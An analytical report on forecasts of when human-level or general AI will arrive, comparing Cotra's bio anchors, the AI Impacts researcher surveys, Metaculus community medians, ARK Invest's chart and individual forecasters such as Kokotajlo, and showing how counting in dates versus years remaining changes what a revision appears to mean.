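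Least squares gives great weight to extreme values, so Barnett repeated the fit without arrival dates after 2100, a cut-off he called arbitrary. The fit to Platt's law improved, and the median forecast was 25 years away. But such a cut-off isn't neutral between the two measures. It allows a forecast of up to 140 years in 1960 but only 80 in 2020, which lowers the slope.

Another commenter saw a plausible median of about 35 years in the same data, but thought the record was barely usable before 1994 and noted that the kind of people making predictions had changed. The commenters also disagreed about whether this mattered. One called the truth of Platt's law a major crux, because if forecasters typically said 10 years, or 60, there would be less reason to suspect that a shared bias had led Cotra to choose inputs that pointed towards thirty. Another replied that it was the least important point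 in the piece, since the dialogue mentions Platt only six times in some 20,000 words and none of the other arguments depend on him.

The second commenter is right about the argument from biology, which would be just as strong or weak if every earlier forecaster had said sixty years. But the law does bear on whether Cotra's 2052 came from the evidence or from a sense of what sounds reasonable. A median of 35 years is weak evidence in either direction on that question, because it doesn't show whether forecasts consistently fell near that distance.

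In his 2022 assessment, Alexander separated two claims. The first is that the average forecast date gets about one year later each year, which he thought was roughly true between 1960 and the present but not obviously true after 1980. The second is that forecasts are on average thirty years away. He found this roughly true as well, but not very damning, because forecasts have to have some average. That average turned out to be 25 years, and Cotra's figure was 32.

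He was nevertheless uneasy about the inputs. Four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though the estimates of the computation required spanned seventeen orders of magnitude. To show how easily a calculation can land on a chosen year, he invented a Victorian who assumes that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon, extrapolates the growth of ocean liners and gets 2052. But when he put his own preferred values into Cotra's spreadsheet, the median moved only to about 2065, partly because some of his changes made the date earlier and others made it later. He concluded that the report had changed his view by an amount that was not "literally zero".

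### The revision, and which inputs were wrong

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2052 to 2040. The date moved 12 years earlier, and the years remaining fell by 14, from 32 to 18. (Measured from the rounded 2050, the changes are 10 and 12.) Her 2022 median would have been 2052 if she had followed Platt's law and forecast thirty years ahead, or if she had kept her original date. She gave an earlier date, so this was a genuine update.

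*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) revisits the report, using John Crox's comparison of its inputs with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall, but she left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%. Together, these factors made effective computing power grow by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 she had expected.

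Alexander describes the gap to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. By simple division, crossing it would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than the 22-year figure implies, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Crox put the newer numbers into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got 2030. That is 22 years earlier than Cotra's median, and it cuts the wait, measured from 2020, from thirty years to ten.

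When OpenPhil mentions algorithmic progress in Yudkowsky's dialogue, Yudkowsky's character jokes that he had been wondering which adjustable parameter let the model hit thirty years so exactly. Cotra's main source had found that the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition task halved about every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because progress on narrow, well-defined tasks probably overstates progress towards transformative AI. This input did most to put her date in the 2050s, but it was the one she had researched least. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on it and that there was massive room for judgement. By 2022 there was evidence for a faster rate, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites a paper by Erdil and Besiroglu that found a halving every nine months. None of this shows that Cotra was aiming for thirty years,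 and her reason for the adjustment was sensible.

Alexander thinks each side was partly right about the larger argument. The new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected to invalidate the calculation hadn't appeared by 2026, and progress had stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra had assumed. But Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come well before 2050. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still stands, because the hard part is estimating how much computation AGI requires, and Cotra got that seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the strange anchors hardly mattered, since the highest and lowest cancel out and the model gives about the same date using only the most plausible anchor.

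Data from 2020 to 2025 can correct the growth rates but can't confirm the requirement, which nobody will know until someone builds the system. Moravec's growth rate was almost exactly right, but his date was wrong because he misjudged the requirement. The corrected date of 2030 could be wrong for the same reason.

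## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Most of the forecasts compared so far came from different people and concerned different milestones. AI Impacts has avoided much of this problem by asking AI researchers almost the same question about HLMI four times since 2016. Each time, it invited people who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences and used the same definition of HLMI.

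| Researchers answered in | Results published | Median HLMI date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2017 | 2061 | 45 |
| June–August 2022 | August 2022 | 2059, later revised to 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| October 2023 | January 2024 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | September 2026 | 2042 | 18 |

The figures for December 2024 come from the news site Portfolio. In every interval, the expected arrival date moved earlier and the expected years remaining fell, so these researchers haven't kept predicting HLMI the same number of years away. The expected years remaining fell by 60% in eight years.

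The two measures differ in how much of the change came before the 2022 survey. With the revised 2060 figure, the arrival date moved 19 years earlier in total, with only one of those years coming before that survey, while the years remaining fell by 27, with seven coming before it.

AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to each respondent's answers, averages the curves with equal weight, and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. That year is the median of the average forecast, which can differ from the median researcher's forecast.

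The samples have also changed. The 2022 survey had 738 responses from people who had published at two conferences, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from people who had published at six. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new conferences held similar opinions to the others. According to the 2024 analysis, its sample of 1,580 people probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than other researchers do, the table understates the fall.

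### From years remaining to dates

AI Impacts and its collaborators changed measures between reports. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gave calendar years for near-term milestones, such as 2024 for translating languages and 2027 for driving a truck. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), it gave years remaining instead, with a 50% chance within 45 years.

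The "eight years shorter" in the 2022 report was again a change in years remaining. In their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write that over the same six years the expected date "moved only one year earlier".

Six of the seven years between those two statements come from the change of measure, and the other comes from a revision to the 2022 result. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that small changes to their code and better data cleaning shifted that result from 2059 to 2060. With the revised figure, the number of years remaining fell by seven.

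Both descriptions are correct, but they give different impressions of the next change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date moved 13 years earlier, which looks like a sudden break after a shift of "only one year". The number of years remaining fell by seven and then by 14, which looks less abrupt, although the first fall took six years and the second took 14 months.

AI Impacts wrote in a post on the 2023 results that the "expected time" to human-level performance dropped by one to five decades. That wording suggests years remaining, but the figures behind it, 13 years for HLMI and 48 for a related question about jobs, are changes in the forecast arrival date. The slip makes little difference here because so little time passed between the surveys.

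The difference between the two measures would matter more over a longer gap between surveys. Portfolio reports both the change in arrival date and a fall in years remaining from 45 to 18. The 18-year figure was already out of date when the results appeared in September 2026, 21 months after researchers had answered. A reader who counted 18 years from publication would get 2044 instead of the survey's date of 2042.

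### Two readings of the 2022 result

Two people who read the 2022 result online concluded that recent progress in AI hadn't changed most researchers' views much. One noted that the forecast date had moved "only two years" since 2016, from 2061 to 2059.

The writer Gwern Branwen saw a large change in the same numbers. He took the Maes-Garreau law to mean that the forecast date should get one year later every year. On that assumption, the forecast should have moved from 2061 to 2067. It moved to 2059 instead, so he counted a fall of eight years, measured from 2067.

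Branwen didn't believe the law. He was addressing people who believe it and also say that AI researchers had seen nothing surprising. If forecast dates normally recede, a date that stays the same is surprising, so those people have to accept that timelines had dropped by almost a decade.

Someone replied by testing the law on the survey data. If researchers expected AI around their own retirement, those with long careers should have predicted fewer years until it arrived. There was little or no correlation between years of experience in the field and predicted years until HLMI, and the slight trend was for experienced researchers to expect a longer wait. Experience is only a stand-in for age, which AI Impacts hadn't asked about.

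The reply is evidence against the law, but it doesn't settle which reading was right. The two readings differ on what a researcher who had learnt nothing new would have said in 2022. Calling the change two years assumes this researcher would still have said 2061, while Branwen's figure of eight years assumes 2067. The 2016 survey contains enough information to estimate the answer.

Branwen also wondered whether the fall was a one-off shock from the rapid growth of AI models. He calculated that if the same fall repeated every six years, the forecast date would meet the current date around 2050. At that rate, the years remaining would have been about 35 in late 2023 and 34 at the end of 2024, but researchers in the next two surveys gave 24 and 18.

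### How much of the change was due to elapsed time

The correction requires at least two points on the earlier curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. A constant hazard with the same median would give 13% within 9 years, so researchers in 2016 expected the hazard to rise slightly.

A Weibull curve through both points has a shape of about 1.17, where 1 is a constant hazard and 2 is the rising hazard used in earlier examples. If six years pass with no arrival and no other news, the new median m, in years from 2016, satisfies

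m^1.17 = 45^1.17 + 6^1.17

This gives m = 48.6, or a date between 2064 and 2065. A gamma curve, the type AI Impacts fits to individual answers, gives almost exactly the same date.

The revised 2022 forecast was 2060, so the genuine update was about 4.6 years towards earlier arrival. Using the 2059 figure that both sides were discussing at the time, the update was 5.6 years. Both figures fall between the two years that one reader saw and Branwen's eight.

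The table below repeats the calculation for the later surveys, using the revised 2022 figure. The drift and the updates are this report's own estimates and don't come from AI Impacts.

| Interval | Change in date | Change in years remaining | Expected drift | Genuine update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier | −7 | 3.6 years later | 4.6 years earlier |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | −14 | 0.7 years later | 13.7 years earlier |
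| 2023 to 2024 | 5 years earlier | −6 | about 1 year later | about 6 years earlier |

The choice of measure matters in the first interval because six years passed and the forecast date hardly moved. In the second interval, which lasted 14 months, any reasonable curve gives an update of 13 to 14 years. Researchers changed their minds about three times as much in the second interval as in the first. The ratio would be 13 if measured by the change in date alone, and only two if measured by the change in years remaining.

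ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Grace and colleagues also mention public letters on AI safety and the first moves towards regulation from the same period. The surveys can't show how much each of these contributed to the change in forecasts. The correction also doesn't separate changes of mind from changes in who answered, since the samples were mostly different people.

The estimated drift is probably a little too large, because the calculation treats the average curve as one person's forecast. Suppose half of the researchers assume a constant hazard with a median arrival 10 years away, and the other half assume one with a median arrival 100 years away. If six years pass with no arrival, each researcher still gives the same number of years, so the group's date moves exactly six years later.

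A single forecaster who held the average curve would instead treat the years that passed without AI arriving as evidence for the slower view. The weight on that view would rise from 50% to 59%, and the median would move later by more than six years. A new survey does not include this adjustment because it counts every respondent equally. The real update from 2016 to 2022 is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the figure in the table, but still at least one year, the amount by which the date moved.

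Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI moved four years later, from 2025 to 2029, while the median moved a year earlier. Six of the nine years before 2025 had passed without HLMI by then. On the 2016 curve, that alone would have moved the 10% date to between 2029 and 2030, so the later date doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more doubtful about early arrival.

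Researchers' near-term expectations in 2022 were thus almost the same as in 2016, after adjusting for the years that had passed without the forecast AI arriving. They had become more confident that it would arrive by the middle of the century. In 2023 the 10% date moved to 2027, about three years earlier than elapsed time alone would have put it, so near-term expectations had changed by then too.

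### How the questions are asked

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for an event to reach set probabilities, and the other half estimate the probability of the event within set numbers of years. Each person answers in the same format throughout the survey. For the HLMI question, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses windows of 10, 20 and 40 years instead of the usual 10, 20 and 50.

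Both versions of the question count years from the day of the survey. A researcher who gave the same answers in 2016 and 2024, perhaps because thirty or forty years felt about right, would have moved their HLMI date eight years later without thinking about a date. The questions may therefore encourage respondents to keep HLMI a constant number of years away.

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 required respondents to pick a calendar year between 2012 and 5000, or "never". The median years for a 50% chance in the four groups surveyed were 2040, 2048, 2050 and 2050. People seem to favor round years when they choose a date, just as they might favor round numbers of years when they estimate the time remaining. Someone who picks 2050 because it is round could easily pick it again five years later, which would give a slope of 0.

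Measuring either effect would take an experiment that asks half of a sample for dates and half for years remaining over several surveys. But the question wording can't explain why the AI Impacts timelines shortened. If it encourages respondents to keep giving the same number of years remaining, it worked against the fall from 45 years to 18, and researchers' views may have changed by more than their answers did. The dispute about 2016 to 2022 is over a few years, so an effect of this kind could be as large as the update.

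The choice between the two versions has a much clearer effect. In 2023, respondents who gave years put HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 24 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

That 17-year gap is larger than the change between any two consecutive surveys. Comparing the probability answers from one survey with the year answers from another would therefore mostly measure the effect of the wording. But both versions show the same 12-year fall from 2022, when the figures were 29 and 46 years, to 2023.

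The question's wording strongly affects the forecast itself, but it had little effect on this revision. Grace and colleagues also tested the fall among respondents who gave years and found that a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0001).

Other steady biases should partly cancel in the same way. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. If surveys over-represent optimists to the same degree each time, every forecast date is too early, but the difference between two surveys is less affected.

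### Jobs instead of tasks

In each survey, a different group of respondents answers a question about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This sounds very close to HLMI, which covers every task, but researchers expect it many decades later.

| Survey | Median date for full automation of labour | Years remaining |
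|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2098 | 74 |

Between 2016 and 2022 this timeline lengthened on both measures, while the HLMI timeline shortened on both. The arrival date moved 28 years later. Unless the hazard was falling, elapsed time accounts for at most six of those years, so forecasts shifted towards later arrival by at least 22 years. The claim that researchers had come to expect human-level AI sooner by 2022 therefore holds only for the HLMI version of the question. From 2022 on, both timelines moved in the same direction.

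Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. They point out that before answering the jobs question, respondents have to think about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one they expect to be among the last to be automated. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also answer the jobs question by picturing machines actually replacing workers, although it is only about whether they could.

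AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the HLMI dates much more widely than the dates for jobs, and argues for a single estimate that combines the two. With separate results, a writer can choose the one that suits their argument. For example, although almost nobody did so, a writer could have used the jobs question to show that timelines had lengthened by 2022.

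### Thirty-two smaller milestones

The surveys also ask when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year. These milestones are closer than HLMI, so they better show how researchers revise forecasts that they can soon check.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks. The median date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier. About 14 months passed between the surveys, so the average number of years remaining fell by about 2.2. If the hazards weren't falling, the average genuine update was between 1.0 and 2.2 years.

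Some of the 11 tasks whose forecast dates moved later may still have been closer than before. The surveys were 14 months apart, so a task whose date moved six months later was eight months closer in October 2023 than in the summer of 2022. Only a task whose date moved more than 14 months later was further away.

The comparison with 2016 looks much worse when stated in dates. Of the 18 tasks in the first survey, 15 had later dates in the more recent surveys and three had earlier ones. Grace and colleagues call the comparison "mixed" because the forecast date for HLMI moved earlier over the same period.

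Many of these delays would be expected even from well-calibrated researchers. In 2016, they predicted that several tasks were less than ten years away. If researchers expected a task in five years and nobody had achieved it after six, any new date had to be later than the old one. The median forecast for HLMI was 45 years away, so six years without it ruled out much less of the distribution and moved the median much less.

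An ordinary record of delays omits tasks that AI has already managed, because nobody forecasts them any more. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not its researchers thought AI could already do it. That keeps the list consistent, but if a task is already feasible, a respondent who puts it two years away has missed a development or judges it by a stricter standard. Correcting for elapsed time doesn't fix either problem.

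### Asking the same people again

Most of these comparisons involve different people each time, and the one follow-up with earlier respondents had a quite different result. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. Among people who had also answered in 2016, the combined forecast date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, and the years remaining rose from 46 to 57. Elapsed time explains less than two years of the 14-year change in date.

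Zhang and colleagues report that researchers they contacted for the first time gave a median date of 2060 for HLMI, and that the comparable date in 2016 was 2058. They call this stability. The two-year difference is also close to the effect of elapsed time alone, since three years without HLMI should have moved the median about a year and a half later.

So the same people had become more sceptical, while the field as a whole appeared not to have changed its view. Newer researchers may have expected HLMI sooner, offsetting the change among the older ones. Differences in wording may also explain the result. AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey altered many questions, including the definition of HLMI, and that much of its data can't be compared directly with the other surveys. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted the earlier respondents again to compare the same people over time, but its headline dates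 come from the wider samples.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel over time, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much impact AI will have had by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

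| Group | Average expected level in 2025 | Average expected level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The 264 experts and superforecasters in this comparison all answered both times, so new participants can't have caused the change. The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

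Although the group's report has "AI Timelines" in its title, the change is in the amount of impact forecast for 2040, not in a date or in years remaining. It is a fixed-event forecast, so the time left for AI to have an impact shrank by nine months between the two rounds. If those months brought less impact than a forecaster had thought possible, the expected level for 2040 should have fallen slightly. In that case, the rise from new information is slightly larger than the table shows.

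In 2026, the panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. The question defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

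The 2050 date is earlier than an ordinary median because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. For someone who holds the median expert's views, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast gives 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points puts the ordinary median in 2057 or 2058. Measuring the panel's next revision will require comparing dates of the same kind, because switching from one kind to the other would look like a change of seven or eight years.

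## Forecasting platforms and charts of years remaining

Surveys give a new result every year or two, while an online forecasting platform can update its median every day. Anyone can submit a prediction on Metaculus, which combines the predictions into a community forecast. The Decoder notes that Metaculus also scores its forecasters, which gives them a reason to return and revise their predictions.

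Two Metaculus questions supply most of the quoted dates. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed in August. For each, forecasters predict when someone will publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions. For the weak question, the system must pass a text-only Turing test (passing as human in conversation), solve a set of pronoun puzzles, score well on a school mathematics exam and play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The general question has a harder Turing test, which lasts two hours and in which judges can send images and audio. The system must also assemble a model car from instructions, answer questions across many academic subjects and solve programming problems.

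80,000 Hours finds this definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so the model car condition could delay the date until well after AI can do remote jobs. But none of the conditions covers long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Metaculus's weak question originally referred to "the first Artificial General Intelligence system", so an old "Metaculus date for AGI" may come from either question.

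### From fifty years to five

The most repeated summary of these forecasts is that AGI went from 50 years away to five. It comes from a chart caption in the 80,000 Hours article, which says the mean estimate fell that far in four years. The article's main text calls the 50 years a median, and the five years must also be a median. In February 2025, the community's median for the general question was 4 April 2030, about five years away. The same forecast gave a 25% probability to dates after April 2038 and 1.7% to dates after 2199, so the mean wait was more than seven years.

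The forecast arrival date moved from about 2070 to 2030, which is 40 years earlier. The other five years of the fall in years remaining are the time that passed between 2020 and 2025 (four years by the caption's count). Elapsed time therefore explains about a tenth of the fall, and the rest came from forecasters changing their minds.

Its share grows as the forecast date gets closer. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) gives an intermediate median of 2040, as of November 2022, and reports that the forecast had shortened by about a decade that spring.

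| Interval | Time elapsed | Change in date | Change in years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to November 2022 | 2–3 years | 30 years earlier | −32 or −33 |
| November 2022 to February 2025 | 2.3 years | 10 years earlier | −12 |
| February 2025 to October 2026 | 1.7 years | 0.6 years later | −1.1 |

In the last row, the number of years remaining fell by less than the 20 months that had passed, because the forecast date moved later.

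A count of years remaining also goes out of date while people are still quoting it. By February 2026, the text of the 80,000 Hours article gave a median of 2033, which was seven years away, but the caption above it still said five. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* avoids this problem by using dates, although its text starts the forecast at 2070 rather than 2060. It also describes the compression as "accelerating", but the Metaculus median had moved two years later over the previous twelve months.

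### ARK Invest's chart

A widely shared chart from the investment firm ARK Invest shows the expected wait for general AI falling from about 80 years to under 10. It appeared in the firm's annual research report, *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), under the heading "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated", and uses Metaculus data as of 3 January 2024. The vertical axis gives years remaining on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, with labels at 80, 50, 34, 18 and 8 years. ARK marks four events on the chart, including the announcement of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 and the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

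Adding each figure to the date of its forecast gives an arrival date. Eighty years from early 2020 is 2100, and 50 years from later in 2020 is 2070. The 34-year forecast came between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it implies a date between 2054 and 2057. Eighteen years from late 2022 is 2040, which matches the World Economic Forum's date, and eight years from January 2024 is 2032. Over this period, the arrival date moved 68 years earlier and the wait fell by 72 years, so the choice of measure hardly matters here.

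Salis, who reposted the chart, writes that forecasters in 2019 put AGI about eighty years away, but neither Metaculus question existed in 2019. ARK labels the chart's starting value of 80 years an average from before GPT-3, although the general question opened only after GPT-3 came out. According to a note on the slide, some of its lines are ARK's own estimates, derived from forecasts for a weaker benchmark. The 80 is presumably one of these estimates. If so, part of the drop to 50 may come from switching between questions.

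From 2024 the chart continues along two paths, labelled "If forecast is well-tuned" and "If forecast error continues". Nobody could know the error in the second label in January 2024, because a forecast's error is its distance from the true arrival date and general AI had not arrived. ARK could see only that forecasters had revised their dates. Extending those revisions also requires choosing a scale, and different scales give very different results.

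### What a logarithmic scale does to a fixed date

A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so a fall from 80 years to 40 takes up as much of the chart as a fall from 8 to 4. This keeps both ends of a series like ARK's readable. But years remaining fall by one each year even if nobody revises the forecast, and each one-year fall is a larger percentage than the last. The table shows this for a forecast that stays fixed at the start of 2033.

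| Start of | Years remaining | Fall over the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | – |
| 2023 | 10 | 23% |
| 2026 | 7 | 30% |
| 2029 | 4 | 43% |
| 2032 | 1 | 75% |

If forecasters keep predicting arrival in 2033, the wait halves from 7 years to 3.5 between the start of 2026 and the middle of 2029, and halves again in half that time. A chart of the years remaining is a straight line on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it bends downwards more and more steeply, as if faster and faster progress kept surprising the forecasters.

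A straight line on the logarithmic chart has the opposite problem. ARK's figures fall by a factor of ten in four years, from 80 to 8. If that ratio held, the wait would be

R = 80 × 10^(−t/4)

where t is the number of years since January 2020. R never reaches zero. Forecasters would put general AI ten months away in January 2028 and one month away in January 2032, and would go on naming shorter and shorter waits forever.

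The arrival date implied by this line moves by 1 − kR years each year, where R is the years remaining and k is the rate at which R shrinks, here about 0.58 a year. The date moves earlier only while R is above 1/k, or about 1.7 years. It would go from 2100 in the first forecast to 2032 in 2024 and reach the middle of 2028 during 2026. From late 2026 onwards, forecasters would keep postponing the date, even though the line would still appear to show acceleration, and by January 2032 the date would be back in 2032.

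The lowest value on ARK's axis is one year, not zero, so readers may also mistake the bottom of the chart for the moment of arrival. The line would reach the bottom in August 2027, when the forecast would still be for August 2028.

Extending the same two endpoints on an ordinary scale puts the arrival in June 2024, because the years remaining fell by 72 in four years, or 18 a year, and only eight were left. The same data therefore imply either an arrival in 2024 or no arrival at all, depending on the axis's scale.

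The later Metaculus readings fit neither a constant ratio nor a fixed arrival date. In November 2025 the wait on the general question was 7.6 years, longer than under either assumption. By October 2026 it was 4.0 years, between the 1.6 years expected from a constant ratio and the 5.2 years expected from a date fixed at 2032.

ARK was right that forecasters could keep being surprised. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred. His evidence comes mostly from benchmarks and company revenue, where the outcomes are known. This is a reason to suspect that forecast dates for general AI are also too late, but it doesn't show how quickly the estimated years remaining should fall.

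A chart of arrival dates avoids most of this problem. A chart of years remaining on a logarithmic scale could include curves showing the years left until a few dates, such as 2030 and 2040, so that readers can see whether a forecast is falling faster than it would from the passage of time alone.

### Later, and sometimes closer

In 2025, after years of moving earlier, the forecast dates began to move later. 80,000 Hours reports that by February 2026 the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and that both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. Since only one year had passed, the forecast number of years remaining had also risen by one.

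Saved copies of the Metaculus pages show what happened to each question.

| Copy from | Weak question: median | Years remaining | General question: median | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | – | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 | July 2032 | 6.9 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 | February 2033 | 6.7 |
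| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 0.9 | November 2030 | 4.0 |

Over the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, the weak question's forecast date moved 16 months later, so the expected wait for weakly general AI grew by about five months. The general question's date also moved later, but by only three months, so the expected wait for general AI shrank by about eight months.

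The general question's slope in that period was about 0.3, inside the range from 0 to 1 where the two measures conflict. At a slope of 1, the arrival date moves later but the years remaining do not change. The weak question's date was two years away in November 2025 and still two years away in June 2026, because it had moved seven months later in seven months.

But small movements in these medians deserve little weight. Longterm Wiki recorded a median of September 2032 for the general question in March 2026. The median had moved five months later by June, then moved back four months by late July. Both swings are larger than the three-month move that produced the conflict. The mix of forecasters also changed, as the number who had answered the general question rose from about 1,500 in February 2025 to 1,800 that November.

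Different forecasters can give very different dates even under the same definition. 80,000 Hours cites a group of superforecasters who in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while the Metaculus community gave 50% by 2040.

By 26 October 2026, most of the lengthening had reversed. In three months, the general question's date moved almost two years earlier and the weak question's almost one year earlier. Because so little time had passed, both measures show that timelines shortened sharply. Metaculus doesn't record why people revise their forecasts, but progress in mathematics may be one reason. Todd notes that an AI system appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, though the result still awaits formal validation. In December 2024, the median AI researcher didn't expect such a result until about 2054.

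The slope of a series like this depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. From February to November 2025, the general question's date moved more than three years later, and from then to October 2026 it moved two and a half years earlier. Joining only the first and last readings gives a mild slope of 0.35, which describes neither period. On ARK's logarithmic chart, the line between those two readings would show years remaining falling by a fifth, even though the forecast date moved seven months later overall.

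### Correcting the Metaculus dates for elapsed time

Metaculus publishes quartiles, the dates by which the forecast reaches 25% and 75%, so part of the earlier curve is available for the correction. The February 2025 forecast gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026, which happens to be almost exactly when the latest copy was made. No such system had arrived, so the baseline is the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%.

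That date lies between the old median, April 2030, and the old upper quartile, April 2038. A straight line between them gives April 2034, and a curve with more of its probability in the earlier years gives about 2033. The community's median in October 2026 was November 2030. New information had therefore moved the forecast two to three years earlier, although the published median was seven months later than the old one.

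Neither simple measure shows an update of that size. The date suggests a small move towards later arrival, while the wait fell by 13 months. The February 2025 forecast had a long tail of late dates and therefore a falling hazard, so its date was expected to drift later by well over the twenty months that elapsed.

This treats the community forecast as one person's view, which probably exaggerates the drift, as it did for the surveys. If elapsed time had instead moved the median by twenty months, the baseline would be December 2031, and the update would still be 13 months towards earlier arrival.

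The lower quartile of the October 2026 forecast for the weak question is 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy, so the community was giving a 25% chance to a period that had already ended. Some forecasters may believe that an existing system already qualifies and that Metaculus has yet to recognise it. Others may have set a date long ago and not updated it since. If no existing system qualifies, that 25% should be removed, and linear interpolation between the published points then moves the median from September 2027 to about October 2028.

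## Individual forecasters who kept or moved their dates

Surveys draw new samples and Metaculus gains new members, so part of any change in their medians may come from a change in who answered. Comparing one person's forecasts over time avoids that problem, although people sometimes change the milestone they are forecasting.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the fullest public records, because AI Futures Project, where both work, has listed their median AGI forecasts with dates and sources. The group defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

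### Kokotajlo's medians

Where Kokotajlo named only a year, the table assumes he meant the middle of it, as AI Futures Project does in its own chart.

| Stated in | Median arrival date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2030 (for a "point of no return") | 9.6 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 7.9 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 |
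| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 |

From December 2022 to January 2025, Kokotajlo's date stayed at 2027 while the wait fell by two years. In February 2024 he stated the same forecast as a number of years, saying that he expected to need his money within three years because the chance of AGI would reach 50% at about that time. If he had repeated "three years" in early 2025, his date would have moved to 2028, but he still said 2027.

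A month later he did say 2028. He said the main reason was an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. He added that a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had probably shaped his intuitions. By January 2026 his median was almost three and a half years later than it had been twelve months before, and the years remaining had roughly doubled, so his timeline had lengthened on both measures. Unless his hazard was falling, new information had made his forecast about two and a half to three and a half years later.

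In 2025, other forecasters also moved their dates later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes this to the limits of training models to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. People in the industry had expected these models to improve at messier work too, but for most of the year they didn't.

Between November 2020 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved about half a year later, a slope of 0.1, and the wait fell from 9.6 years to 4.9. Someone who heard only those two forecasts would conclude that he had held his date, but the change over the last twelve months alone looks very different.

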